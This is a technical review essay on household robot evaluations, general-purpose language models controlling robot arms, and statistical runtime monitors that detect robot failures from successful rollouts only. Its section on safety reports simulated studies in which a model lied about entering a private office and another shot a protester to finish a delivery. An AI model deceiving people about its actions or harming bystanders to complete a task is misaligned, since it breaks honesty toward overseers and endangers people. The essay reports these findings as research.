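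This evidence covers only tasks in the training data. The comparison also removed all the recorded attempts, not only those from reinforcement learning. The evidence therefore doesn't show that practice on familiar tasks improves success in an unfamiliar home. Ai and colleagues suggest letting the robot practise the new task itself, but leave that to future work.

### Helix 2.5 in thirty rented homes

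Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its humanoid was working in them without new training. The robot had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. It completed 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to a Chinese news report, 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* describes strict scoring with no partial credit. To pass the tidying test, the robot had to put away all of the 13 to 15 toys on the floor. Towels had to be fully folded and in the basket. A trial also failed if a person made a single safety intervention.

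Such rules produce considerably lower scores than the rules used for π0.5. Suppose a robot has a 96% chance of putting away each toy, independently of the others. Its chance of clearing a room of 14 toys is then $0.96^{14}$, or about 56%. The same robot would score 96% if each toy earned a point. Helix 2.5's 56% may therefore reflect quite reliable individual movements, but the robot would still fail to tidy the living room nearly half the time. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) also describes a substantial gap between these demonstrations and dependable household work.

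Figure attributes the result to Index, its dataset of human behaviour. The company first trained a general model on Index, then adapted it to each chore with data collected in other places. The same network trained on the same chore data without Index succeeded in 9% of trials. This is a good test of whether pretraining matters, but the network without Index started from random weights, whereas Figure's previous model (Helix 02) and most other VLAs start from a vision-language model. The gap between 9% and 56% therefore shows how much Index helps compared with no pretraining, but not how much it adds to the usual vision-language pretraining.

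The comparison with Helix 02, which needed data from the place where it would work, may be more informative. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 had the same success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 had at a single site, using half as much data to adapt to the chores. This resembles the finding for π0.5 that data from about 100 other locations could replace data from the test rooms.

Others in the industry disagree with Figure and say that its model doesn't really generalise, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). How well the 56% supports Figure's interpretation depends partly on what counts as "unseen".

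### What was actually new?

In none of these tests was everything new to the robot.

| Test | New to the policy | Already in its training | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, real homes | homes and the objects in them | the chores | points for completed steps |
| π0.7, kitchens and bedrooms | rooms | many of the skills needed | share of instructions followed |
| π0.7, air fryer | the task and its setting | similar appliances, in human videos and outside datasets | points for completed steps |
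| π0.7, shirt folding | the combination of task and robot | folding on other robots, other tasks on this one | completed shirts |
| Helix 2.5 | homes, toys, towels and bedding | the three chores | completed chores |

Figure used an AI model and human reviewers to check that the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the data for the three chores. As 腾讯科技 describes it, that check did not cover Index. 爱范儿 reports that no single test task made up more than 1.90% of Index, but a small share of such a large dataset can still be a lot of training data, even though video of a person is less useful to a robot than a recording of its own arms. According to 腾讯科技, Index now grows by about 35 minutes of human activity every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day. If bed-making were at the 1.90% limit, a single day would add over 900 hours of people making beds.

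Ai and colleagues have the same difficulty with π0.7. They did not deliberately collect robot data for the air fryer, but their dataset is so large that related skills may appear in it under another label or as part of another task. They argue that generalisation consists of recombining familiar skills, and that it makes little difference to a user whether a behaviour is entirely new. That is reasonable when the user's chores resemble something in the data, but the difference matters a great deal for predicting how the robot will behave when they don't.

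### How many trials, and whose homes?

Percentages from robot trials are often less precise than they look. A robot that succeeds in 18 of 20 trials has a measured success rate of 90%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%, so the policy could fail almost one time in three or hardly ever. Comparisons between policies are even less precise. If one policy succeeds in 18 of 20 trials and another in 14 of 20, the measured rates are 90% and 70%, but two equally good policies would differ by at least that much nearly one time in four.

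With 420 trials, chance matters less. If each trial is treated as independent, the interval for Helix 2.5 is about 52% to 61%. But the trials averaged only 14 per home, and trials in the same home share furniture, floor and lighting. At the extreme, if every trial in a home had the same outcome, the test would amount to 30 observations, and the interval would widen to between roughly 40% and a little over 70%. The right interval is probably wider than the first and narrower than the second.

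The small number of homes limits the π0.5 result much more. If a robot worked well in only 37% of all homes, it would still work well in all three homes of a random sample about one time in 20. Repeating each task ten times makes the score for those three homes more precise, but it doesn't show how well the robot would work in other homes.

These calculations also assume that the homes were a random sample of those where the robot might work. Figure rented its homes, all in one region, according to Adcock's announcement. A rented home may have wider passages or less clutter than one where a family with small children lives. The evaluation was blind, according to 爱范儿, which helps make the comparison between 56% and 9% fair but can't correct for homes that are easier than average. Both companies also chose their own chores and scoring rules.

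Results also depend on which trials are discarded. Black and colleagues left out trials they had cancelled because of robot faults, time limits or other causes. This is sensible for comparing two policies on the same robot, but a household would count a robot that breaks down halfway through the dishes as a failure. Figure's rule on interventions is closer to that standard.

A success rate also doesn't show how long the work takes. Epoch AI, a research organisation, assesses autonomous robots on reliability, speed compared with a person, cost and operating constraints, and transfer to new environments and objects. The home tests mainly measure reliability and transfer. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that in Figure's video the robot took over five minutes to fold four towels, although it tidied a room in about a minute and a half. In the tidying video,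 the robot failed on its first attempt to grasp the last item, then succeeded from another angle. Plain behaviour cloning often lacks this kind of recovery, but one clip can't show how often the robot recovers this way.

Epoch AI selects tasks partly by whether there are enough demonstrations or deployments to judge them. This is unavoidable, but the evidence therefore mostly covers chores that companies have chosen to show. Physical Intelligence and Figure both tested tidying up, making beds and folding cloth. In these chores the objects stay where they are until the robot touches them, and a dropped toy or a badly folded towel does little damage. The results are weaker evidence of how well the robots would handle a pan of hot oil, or work in a kitchen where somebody else is cooking.

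## Do general-purpose language models cope better with unfamiliar tasks?

π0.7 could carry out the steps of cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, but a person first had to work out what the steps were. A general-purpose language model has read plenty about air fryers. Engineers already use such models as planners, which choose the next step and leave the movement to a trained policy. In 2026, several groups tested whether a language model could choose the movements too, with no fine-tuning for robots.

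Early results were weak. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) gave several language models control of simulated and real robots. On LIBERO's 40 standard tasks, the models made some progress but completed at most 5.5% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, did far better, but only on some kinds of task.

### How a language model moves an arm

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison, which uses RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. At each turn, the model receives images from a head camera and two wrist cameras, along with the joint angles and the position, orientation and opening of each gripper. It replies with a target for one or both grippers and a short note explaining the move. To pick up a pair of scissors, for example, it might send the right gripper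 to a point above the hinge, then lower it, close it and lift.

Ordinary motion-planning software moves the arm between those targets. It rejects targets the arm can't reach, calculates a path for the joints and executes it at 25 steps per second. The model then gets new images and a report of how far the gripper ended up from the target. It can make up to 100 of these calls per attempt, and the simulator also limits total movement. The model gets no depth measurements or object positions, so it has to estimate distances from the images.

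None of this software is learned, and there is no ready-made "pick" or "place" command, so the language model has to work out both what to do and where to put the gripper.

### Results on RoboDojo

Zhang and colleagues gave Astra 50 attempts at each task, or 2,100 trials in all. Its average success rate was 22.48%, compared with 19.34% for DM0.5, the best of 40 public robot policies, and 6.91% for π0.5. Astra's result doesn't extend to language models in general. GPT-5.5, with the same interface and number of trials, scored 0.88%, and DeepSeek-Flash scored 1.92% in a smaller test.

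The average hides large differences between the five groups of tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task group | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Best public policy for that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.50 | 10.95 | 17.00 |
| Precision | 4.00 | 16.75 | 20.42 |
| Long tasks | 8.25 | 19.50 | 32.25 |
| Memory | 38.67 | 47.44 | 47.44 |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.00 | 2.08 | 4.42 |

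Each group has equal weight in the average, so Astra's lead depends on the mix of tasks. DM0.5 beat Astra in three of the five groups. Picking the best public policy for each group after seeing the results would give an average of 24.3%, slightly higher than Astra's. The generalisation score averages attempts in standard scenes with attempts in randomised ones, so it only partly measures how well a policy copes with change.

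### Choosing the right tile and failing to place it

Results differ even more on individual tasks. Astra completed 40% of attempts at a task where the robot has to finish an equation, and none of the public policies ever succeeded. In a mahjong task, the best public policy succeeded 90% of the time and Astra never did, although Zhang and colleagues describe an attempt in which it correctly chose the tile that matched the opponent's play. Astra succeeded 2% of the time at adding a block to a tower, compared with 78.7% for the best policy. It knocked the tower over while reaching for the block.

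These results suggest that understanding a task and executing it precisely are separate abilities. The trained policies could grasp and place objects but couldn't work out which symbol completed the equation, while Astra often worked out what to do but couldn't do it accurately enough.

Astra also outperformed public policies on two tasks that require a lot of physical skill, so the division isn't simply between thinking and moving. It pushed a T-shaped block into position in 60% of attempts, while no public policy managed more than 0.7%. Its partial-credit score for folding clothes was 76.4 out of 100, compared with 57.5 for the best of the four strongest public policies. Perhaps the division depends on how much error a task tolerates, since clothes can still be folded with a fold slightly out of place, but a test tube that misses its hole by a centimetre doesn't go in.

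Measurements in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation. When Astra estimated the distance from the camera to objects in three example tasks, its average errors were between 1.9 and 3.8 centimetres. That is accurate enough for finding a bowl but much too coarse for inserting a tube. The paper also introduces a benchmark, LIBERO-GeoMotion, whose tasks are easy to understand but need exact alignment and coordinated turning. Without demonstrations, Astra succeeded in 11.1% of its attempts at these tasks.

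Some failures occur because a plan doesn't account for the physical consequences of its steps. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the robot had to open a drawer and put a bowl in it. Astra opened the drawer, which then blocked the arm's path to the bowl. The order of steps made sense in words, but a person looking at the scene would probably have noticed the problem.

### New tasks and altered tasks

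RoboDojo provides demonstrations for training, and the π0.5 weights released for it were trained further on its tasks. RoboLab, a simulated benchmark, is a fairer test of unfamiliar tasks because it provides no training data for its test tasks. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reports results on ten RoboLab tasks, mostly picking up and placing objects with one arm, with five attempts at each. Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts, and π0.5 succeeded in 18.

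The 98% probably overstates how well Astra does on RoboLab as a whole. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), which tests the model on twelve benchmarks, describes its success there as only moderate. The ten tasks that the Galbot Team chose may have been easier than the rest.

Astra, the general-purpose model, was far ahead when the task was new to every system, but it was about level with the trained policies on LIBERO-Plus, where they knew the tasks and only the scenes had changed. Zhou and colleagues gave Astra demonstrations and the exact camera positions, and measured a success rate of 83.5% over 400 attempts. The published rates for two trained policies, π0.5 and starVLA-π, are 83.9% and 85.5%.

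Astra also did worse with an unfamiliar kind of hand. On RoboCasa GR1, where a simulated humanoid has hands with several jointed fingers, it succeeded in 19% of attempts. OpenWAM-α, a trained world-action model, has a published score of 60.5%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that having to choose a pose for every finger makes the problem much harder to solve by reasoning, but they didn't test this.

### Correcting mistakes during an attempt

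Because Astra gets a report of each miss, it may be able to correct itself during an attempt. Zhang and colleagues tested this by interfering with eight pick-up scenes that Astra had already solved. It still succeeded in all eight when they turned every camera image upside down, in six when they mirrored the images, and in three when they shifted each movement by a random distance averaging 10 centimetres.

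In another condition, Zhang and colleagues reversed the signs of the coordinates without explaining the change. Astra succeeded in four of eight scenes. In one of them, it wrote after a few moves that it had confused forwards with backwards, and then changed direction. They also reversed the permitted range of coordinates in its instructions, which may have given it a hint. The test shows that Astra can recover, but it doesn't show whether Astra recovers better than a VLA would, because they didn't put any trained policy through the same disturbances.

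Demonstrations have had mixed effects. Zhang and colleagues gave Astra one example from a different layout on 34 RoboDojo tasks. Its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the example consisted of images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% when it was text. On five LIBERO-Plus tasks, Zhou and colleagues raised success from 64% to 86% by supplying video frames, written steps and the recorded movements. The prompts differed, so it is unclear why the results differ. A demonstration may help only if the new scene is close enough to it. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that the benefit weakens as test tasks become less similar to the demonstrated ones.

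A VLA can also use demonstrations this way. In *VICTR*, Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 to use short pieces of demonstrations that a program retrieves while the robot works. On real tasks outside its training data, success rose from 6.2% to 23.8%.

### Letting a trained policy do the moving

If failures of understanding are separate from failures of precise movement, combining two models should work better than using either alone. The Galbot Team tested this on ten RoboDojo tasks, attempting each five times. π0.5 proposed a sequence of 50 actions, and Astra either let the robot execute the first part or replaced the sequence with a short correction.

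Astra and π0.5 together succeeded in 48% of attempts, compared with 26% for Astra alone and 15.67% for π0.5 in published results adjusted to the same mix of tasks. π0.5 produced about 86% of the executed steps, so Astra intervened fairly rarely. The gains were large for building a tower and putting bottles in a bin, where the trained movements were useful. Astra scored higher alone on sorting objects, including when the instruction described the categories in words.

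Adding π0.5 to Astra didn't help on RoboLab. The combination succeeded in 46 of 50 attempts and Astra alone in 49, a difference too small to mean much. π0.5 had no training on these tasks, and the Galbot Team suggest that Astra may have had to correct its unsuitable proposals. A trained policy seems to help when its movements fit the task, which is least likely when the task is unfamiliar.

### Text, interface and time

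Differences in the test conditions could explain part of these results. On RoboDojo, the language models received a written description of each task and of how the simulator awards points, while the public policies received only the ordinary instruction. The extra text can't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.5 also received it and almost always failed. But it may have helped Astra, which Zhang and colleagues did not test without it. They also can't rule out that OpenAI's training data contained material about the benchmark.

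The interface may also have made Astra's movements look worse than they could be. A command that specifies a single target position is poorly suited to a continuous motion such as pouring, and a model without depth measurements has to guess distances. On four difficult LIBERO-Plus tasks, Zhou and colleagues raised success from 47.5% to 60% by telling Astra where the cameras were, and to 67.5% by supplying a depth map with the images. With 40 attempts per condition, these figures are rough, but they suggest that some apparent failures of control come from missing information. Astra still failed in about a third of attempts with the depth map, so missing depth isn't the only problem.

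The most important factor may be the number of corrections a model can make. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Astra studied RoboDojo's training demonstrations and prepared notes and small programs before the test, then was allowed up to ten times the usual number of movement steps. Success roughly tripled, to 81.9%, and the precision tasks gained the most. Despite the 4% precision score, Astra can complete many of these tasks eventually, but it can't do so reliably within the normal limit.

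Extra attempts are easier to allow in a simulator, where objects stay put while the model computes. Zhou and colleagues report that a RoboDojo attempt took 28 minutes on average, more than ten times as long as with the trained starVLA policies. In one of the Galbot Team's walking tests, 30 seconds of simulated movement required 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours of computing. The simulator paused during these calls, but a real robot would have fallen over long before the first answer arrived.

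Real robots also can't keep trying after breaking something. Zhang and colleagues stopped their hardware tests because Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. Of the 33 trials they kept, one was a complete success, but these trials were a selected sample, so this is not an estimate of reliability. Zhou and colleagues measured 40% success on their own real tasks without demonstrations. Their system was reliable at basic picking and placing but failed completely at some tasks that needed careful alignment.

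### Good answers in text, unsafe actions in a room

Such a robot may do harm by misunderstanding the situation around it, as well as by moving unsafely. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026), a study published for Anthropic, compares what Claude models do in written scenarios with what they do when controlling a simulated robot. The study tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations, each presented both as a text description and as a simulated scene in which the model had to perceive its surroundings and act.

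The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but in the simulator they often misread their surroundings and acted much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In another scenario, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so these counts don't estimate how often a robot would do such things in a real home. The comparison between the two forms is more informative. A text description already states the relevant facts, such as that a toddler is in the room and that the object is a knife. A robot has to notice both facts for itself, and good judgement doesn't help if it misses one. Poor perception may explain why the robot went into the office, but it can't fully explain the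 denial, because the count covers only cases where the model at least suspected the truth.

Models can also differ in how they respond to an event unrelated to their task. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) put five models in charge of a simulated delivery robot whose tools included a gun. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and carried on with the delivery. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of the model in the manipulation tests, never shot anyone, and neither did Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. All five models had the same instruction to deliver a package, which didn't cover what to do about the protester, so the difference came from the models' judgement.

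## How can failure be detected using only records of success?

Engineers usually have too few recorded failures to build a runtime monitor by training a classifier on successful and failed rollouts. Demonstrations are successes by design, and causing failures on purpose can damage the robot or hurt somebody nearby. Even a large collection of failures is likely to be incomplete, because a single policy can fail in many ways. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, show this with a policy that puts a square nut on a peg. The policy sometimes never picked up the nut, sometimes dropped it early or late, and sometimes left it tilted on the peg. A classifier trained only on dropped nuts may not recognise a tilted nut as a failure.

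Some researchers generate the missing examples of failure. *FailureGen* (2026) uses a world model to simulate a movement from a failed rollout in the scene from a successful one, so it still requires some real failures. Other monitors need only successful rollouts, often 50 or fewer. They check for observations unlike those in the successful rollouts and for inconsistency in the policy's actions. Inconsistency is easy to check in a generative policy because the policy can produce many action chunks from the same image.

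### Where to set the alarm

Either warning sign can be expressed as a score at each step, and the monitor then needs a threshold. *Conformal prediction* sets one from successful runs alone. Suppose a robot completes 50 successful pick-ups. Engineers note the highest score that each run reached at any step, and sort these 50 numbers from smallest to largest. For $M$ calibration runs and a target false alarm rate of $\delta$, the threshold is the number at rank

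$$r = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 runs and a target of 10%, $51 \times 0.9 = 45.9$, so the threshold is the 46th smallest score.

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. If a new successful run comes from the same distribution as the other 50, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 51st among them. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8%. Because the comparison uses each run's highest score, this bound covers a false alarm at any point in the rollout.

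Using 50 instead of 51 in the formula raises the false alarm probability to 6/51, or 11.8%, because the threshold is then the plain 90th percentile, which is the 45th smallest of the 50 scores. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) describes a monitor that uses the plain percentile and therefore treats its false alarm level as approximate. Small calibration sets also limit how low the false alarm target can be. With ten runs, even a threshold at the highest score allows a false alarm probability of 1/11, or 9.1%. A 5% guarantee needs at least 19 runs.

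The bound holds on average over all the calibration sets engineers might have collected, but any particular 50 runs may be unusually smooth or rough. With the threshold at the 46th score, the long-run false alarm rate would be between about 3% and 19% for 95% of calibration sets.

The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures. A monitor that gave each rollout a random score would satisfy it while detecting only about 10% of failures. Agia and colleagues point out that guaranteeing detection would require calibrating on failed rollouts as well.

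### Sentinel compares successive plans

Agia and colleagues built Sentinel, which combines two detectors and raises an alarm if either does. The faster one, STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), compares overlapping action chunks. In one task, the policy predicts 16 actions, executes four, and then predicts 16 more. The last 12 actions of the old chunk and the first 12 of the new one cover the same moments, so they should agree if the task is going as expected.

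Comparing one old chunk with one new chunk would cause false alarms, because a policy that knows two good grasps may sample a different one each time. STAC therefore samples 32 to 256 chunks at each prediction and compares the two sets. One of its distance measures is the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\hat D = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)], \qquad k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{\beta}\right)$$

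Here $a$ and $a'$ are overlapping parts of chunks from the old prediction, and $b$ and $b'$ are the same parts of chunks from the new one. The similarity $k$ is 1 for identical sequences and close to 0 for very different ones, and $\beta$ sets how quickly it falls as the sequences differ more. Suppose every chunk moves the robot toward either the handle or the rim of a cup, and chunks with the same target are nearly identical. If both sets are split evenly between handle and rim, the distance is $0.5 + 0.5 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0$. If all the old chunks move toward the handle and all the new ones toward the rim, it is $1 + 1 - 0 = 2$.

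STAC's score is the running total of these distances:

$$\eta_t = \hat D_1 + \hat D_2 + \dots + \hat D_t$$

The running total lets STAC detect slight jitter that continues throughout a rollout.

The slower detector is a vision-language model that receives a video of the rollout so far, at about one frame per second. The prompt contains a description of the task, the elapsed time, the time limit, and instructions to write questions about the movement, answer them, and then judge whether the robot is failing. Agia and colleagues queried the model twice per rollout.

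The researchers tested Sentinel on diffusion policies for four tasks. In simulation, a robot pushed a T-shaped block into place, two mobile robots closed a box with three lids, and two covered an object with a cloth. In the laboratory, a robot pushed a chair under a table. The researchers changed the sizes or positions of the objects. They set thresholds at the 95th percentile of 50 successful runs in simulation and ten on the real robot. The percentages in the table combine familiar and changed conditions, and false alarms are shown as a share of successful rollouts. STAC used a different distance measure for the chair task.

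| Task | Detector | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box | STAC | 99 | 6 |
| | Vision-language model | 77 | 9 |
| | Sentinel (both) | 100 | 13 |
| Covering an object | STAC | 12 | 7 |
| | Vision-language model | 85 | 7 |
| | Sentinel (both) | 88 | 11 |
| Pushing a chair | STAC | 80 | 10 |
| | Vision-language model | 90 | 0 |
| | Sentinel (both) | 100 | 10 |

The baselines included the distance of an observation from those in successful runs, the variance of the sampled actions, and the diffusion model's own training loss. On boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the distance score flagged every successful rollout, while STAC flagged only 7% of them. This is good evidence for monitoring actions as well as images. STAC was not the only good method for the box, since the training loss detected every failure with 9% false alarms. In the block-pushing task, which has many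 valid solutions, only STAC had a balanced accuracy above 90%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes passed.)

The chair results come from only ten successes and ten failures. The method detected all ten failures, but its true detection rate could still be as low as 69%.

With boxes of unfamiliar sizes, Sentinel raised the alarm after an average of 14 seconds, within a 24-second limit. The vision-language model alone took 21 seconds. In the cloth task, which lasted 13 seconds, its alarms came at 12 seconds. Agia and colleagues ran the detectors on recorded rollouts, so a live alarm could come even later. GPT-4o, one of the models they used, took an average of 14 seconds to reply, which is longer than the whole cloth task.

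The choice of model also mattered a lot. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 95% of successful rollouts in the cloth task and 9% in the box task. With the same prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 16% in the cloth task and 65% in the box task. The table uses the better model for each task, and for the cloth it uses a majority vote over three prompts. Engineers could find these false alarms using only successful runs, but they would need failed runs to check how many failures the model detects. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may be faster and more consistent.

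### FAIL-Detect learns what success looks like

STAC is slow because it samples hundreds of action chunks. On the nut task, Xu and colleagues measured it at 1.45 seconds per step. Their own system, FAIL-Detect, scores each step with a network trained on successful demonstrations, and its best scoring method took 0.04 seconds.

That score, logpZO, works like a flow-matching policy in reverse. A network learns to turn observations $O_t$ (image features and the robot's state) into noise $Z_{O_t}$, and the score is the squared length of the result:

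$$s_t = \|Z_{O_t}\|^2$$

If the observation resembles the training data, the result should look like ordinary Gaussian noise. An observation in the nut task is 274 numbers, so a familiar one should score about 274 on average. An unfamiliar one tends to end up farther from zero.

Another strong score came from *random network distillation* (RND), which uses two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's output. The second is trained only on data from successful runs, so a large gap between the two outputs suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

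FAIL-Detect also lets the threshold vary over the rollout. Suppose the score is normally about 250 while the arm reaches for the nut and 300 while it grasps. A constant threshold of 340 would miss a score of 320 during the reach, although that is well above normal for that phase. Xu and colleagues therefore divide the successful calibration runs into two groups. The first gives the average score $\mu_t$ at each time, and the second shows how far successful runs rise above that average. The threshold is

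$$\gamma_t = \mu_t + h\,w_t$$

where $w_t$ sets the shape of the margin over time. To find $h$, the program takes each run's largest deviation from the average, divided by $w_t$, and applies conformal prediction to these numbers. The bound on false alarms again covers the whole rollout.

The tests used four simulated robomimic tasks, including Tool Hang, with and without a 10-centimetre camera shift partway through. A real two-armed robot also folded a towel and wiped up a spill, under changes that included a person pulling the towel, a crumpled towel with a spatula beside it, and a cleaning cloth in a new colour. One baseline was STAC without the vision-language model, which was tested only in simulation because it was too slow for the real robot. The other, PCA-kmeans, measures how far an observation is from the nearest of 64 typical training observations.

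FAIL-Detect's balanced accuracy averaged about 75% in simulation and 74% on the real robot when the best of its scores was used for each task. These averages are somewhat optimistic, because identifying the best score for a task requires failures to test it on. Among single scores, logpZO did best in 10 of 16 simulated comparisons, STAC in three and PCA-kmeans in none. In a later five-task comparison by Römer and colleagues, logpZO detected 55% of failures with 16% false alarms.

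When Xu and colleagues gave STAC a varying threshold, its alarms came earlier in all eight simulated settings, although a weighted measure of accuracy fell in three. In the unaltered nut task, the alarms moved from step 352 to step 119. Successful rollouts in that task took 151 steps on average, so the original alarms came long after a successful run would have ended.

A threshold that varies with elapsed time assumes that events happen at their usual times. If a robot grasps the nut on the second attempt, every later score arrives late and may cause a false alarm. Changed conditions can also alter a robot's speed, so *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* uses a constant threshold.

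### FIPER waits for both signs

An unfamiliar image is often harmless, and a policy may be briefly uncertain during a successful rollout. FIPER, a failure-prediction monitor from Römer and colleagues (2025), therefore raises an alarm only when the observations look unfamiliar and the actions are uncertain at the same time.

For the observations, FIPER uses RND:

$$s_{\text{RND}}(O_t) = \|f_\theta(O_t) - g(O_t)\|$$

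Here $g$ is the fixed random network and $f_\theta$ is the one trained on successful rollouts. Both receive the policy's embedding of the observation instead of the raw image. The policy's image encoder has learned to filter out details that don't affect its actions, and RND did much worse on raw images.

For the actions, the monitor samples a batch of chunks and looks at where each would put the gripper at each future step. It divides the space into cells and computes the *action-chunk entropy* (ACE):

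$$s_{\text{ACE}} = -\sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \sum_{c} p_{i,c} \log_2 p_{i,c}$$

The chunk has $H$ steps, and $p_{i,c}$ is the share of samples that fall in cell $c$ at step $i$. Suppose that at one step, half the samples put the gripper at 30 centimetres and half at 40. The entropy is 1 bit, because there are two clear options. If the samples instead spread evenly over eight one-centimetre cells between 31 and 39 centimetres, the entropy is 3 bits. The standard deviation, however, is larger in the first case, at 5 centimetres compared with about 2.3 in the second.

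Entropy also avoids a problem with STAC. Suppose the old chunks are split evenly between the handle and the rim, and the new chunks all target the handle. STAC's distance is $0.5 + 1 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ although nothing has gone wrong, while the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.

FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window of recent predictions and compares each sum with its own threshold. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing the T-shaped block) and two with real robots (shaping a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair). They used 50 calibration runs for each simulated task and ten for each real one, and 1,540 test rollouts in all. The table gives percentages averaged over the five tasks, with the alarm time as a share of the maximum rollout length.

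| Monitor | What it measures | Failures detected | False alarms | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | observations | 99 | 76 | 9 |
| logpZO | observations | 55 | 16 | 35 |
| RND on actions | actions | 43 | 20 | 34 |
| STAC | actions | 52 | 17 | 42 |
| RND on embeddings | observations | 89 | 55 | 18 |
| ACE | actions | 92 | 44 | 25 |
| FIPER | both | 92 | 35 | 30 |

FIPER had the highest balanced accuracy, 78%. PCA-kmeans raised alarms much sooner, but Römer and colleagues note in their 2026 study of flow-based policies that a monitor can get a good alarm time by flagging almost everything immediately. FIPER's results varied by task. It detected every failure in the chair task, with 7% false alarms, but 75% of failures in block sorting, with 43% false alarms.

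A false alarm rate of 35% would be a serious problem for a reliable robot. At FIPER's average rates, a robot that succeeds at 90 of 100 chores would trigger about nine correct alarms and 31 or 32 false ones, so more than three quarters of the alarms would be false.

STAC did much worse in this comparison than in Agia and colleagues' own tests. Its balanced accuracy on the block-pushing task was 71%, even though the rollouts came from the same dataset. A likely reason is that Römer and colleagues used a sliding window instead of STAC's original running total. A failed rollout usually continues until the time limit, so its total keeps growing after a successful run would have ended. Römer and colleagues found that running totals raised accuracy but made alarms come much later, and that they worked best when failures lasted much longer than successes. A simple timer might do almost as well in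 those cases.

For each monitor, Römer and colleagues also chose the window length and threshold type that gave the best results on the test tasks. This treats the monitors equally, but engineers without failed rollouts could not tune a monitor this way.

### When the guarantee lapses

FIPER's results in the table have no guarantee on false alarms. The threshold that worked best limits the score at each time step separately, so the chance of a false alarm grows over the rollout. With a varying threshold like FAIL-Detect's, which does have a guarantee, FIPER detected 72% of failures with 16% false alarms, and its alarms came 47% of the way through the maximum rollout length instead of 30%.

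Even that 16% is above the targets, which ranged from 1% to 10%. Römer and colleagues attribute this to the altered conditions in many test rollouts, since the guarantee covers only rollouts from the same distribution as the calibration rollouts. They also used the same successful rollouts to train the RND network and set the thresholds, which the proof doesn't allow.

The argument about ranks can fail when conditions change. If a new lamp raises the score of every successful run, a new successful run is no longer equally likely to take any of the 51 places. If all the new scores are above the 46th calibration score, every success causes an alarm. Something close to this happened on Xu and colleagues' real robot, where some scoring methods, using thresholds set in familiar scenes, flagged every successful rollout in altered scenes.

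Most methods did better when Xu and colleagues set the thresholds using successful runs from the altered scene. But that requires collecting successful runs in every new kitchen, where a robot that needs a monitor may not succeed often. Xu and colleagues also suggest that some flagged successes should perhaps count as failures, because the robot was slow or jerky. This is reasonable if the user finds jerky movement unacceptable, but engineers would have to decide that before calibration. Agia and colleagues did so by removing runs with jitter from their calibration data, so that the monitor wouldn't treat jitter as normal.

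The calibration runs also have to come from the policy itself. When Agia and colleagues used human demonstrations instead, false alarms increased significantly, which they attribute to compounding error. A threshold can become outdated even if the robot stays in the same room. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behavior as reasons such guarantees don't strictly hold in use.

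### Consistent and wrong

A monitor that checks only observations can miss a failure that starts in a familiar-looking scene. In the pretzel task, Römer and colleagues sometimes rotated the rope about its own axis. The first images looked normal, and no monitor could detect the problem from the images until the rope bent differently and sprang back after the robot put it down. Xu and colleagues also found that their learned scores sometimes neglected the images and relied on simple information about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open.

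More seriously, monitors that check actions can miss a policy that is consistently and confidently wrong. In the cloth task, the policy succeeded only 3% of the time when the object was in unfamiliar positions. It usually failed because it let go of the cloth too early, but its successive plans agreed with each other, so STAC detected just 12% of the failures. A policy that stalls can also escape detection, because a constant prediction is perfectly consistent.

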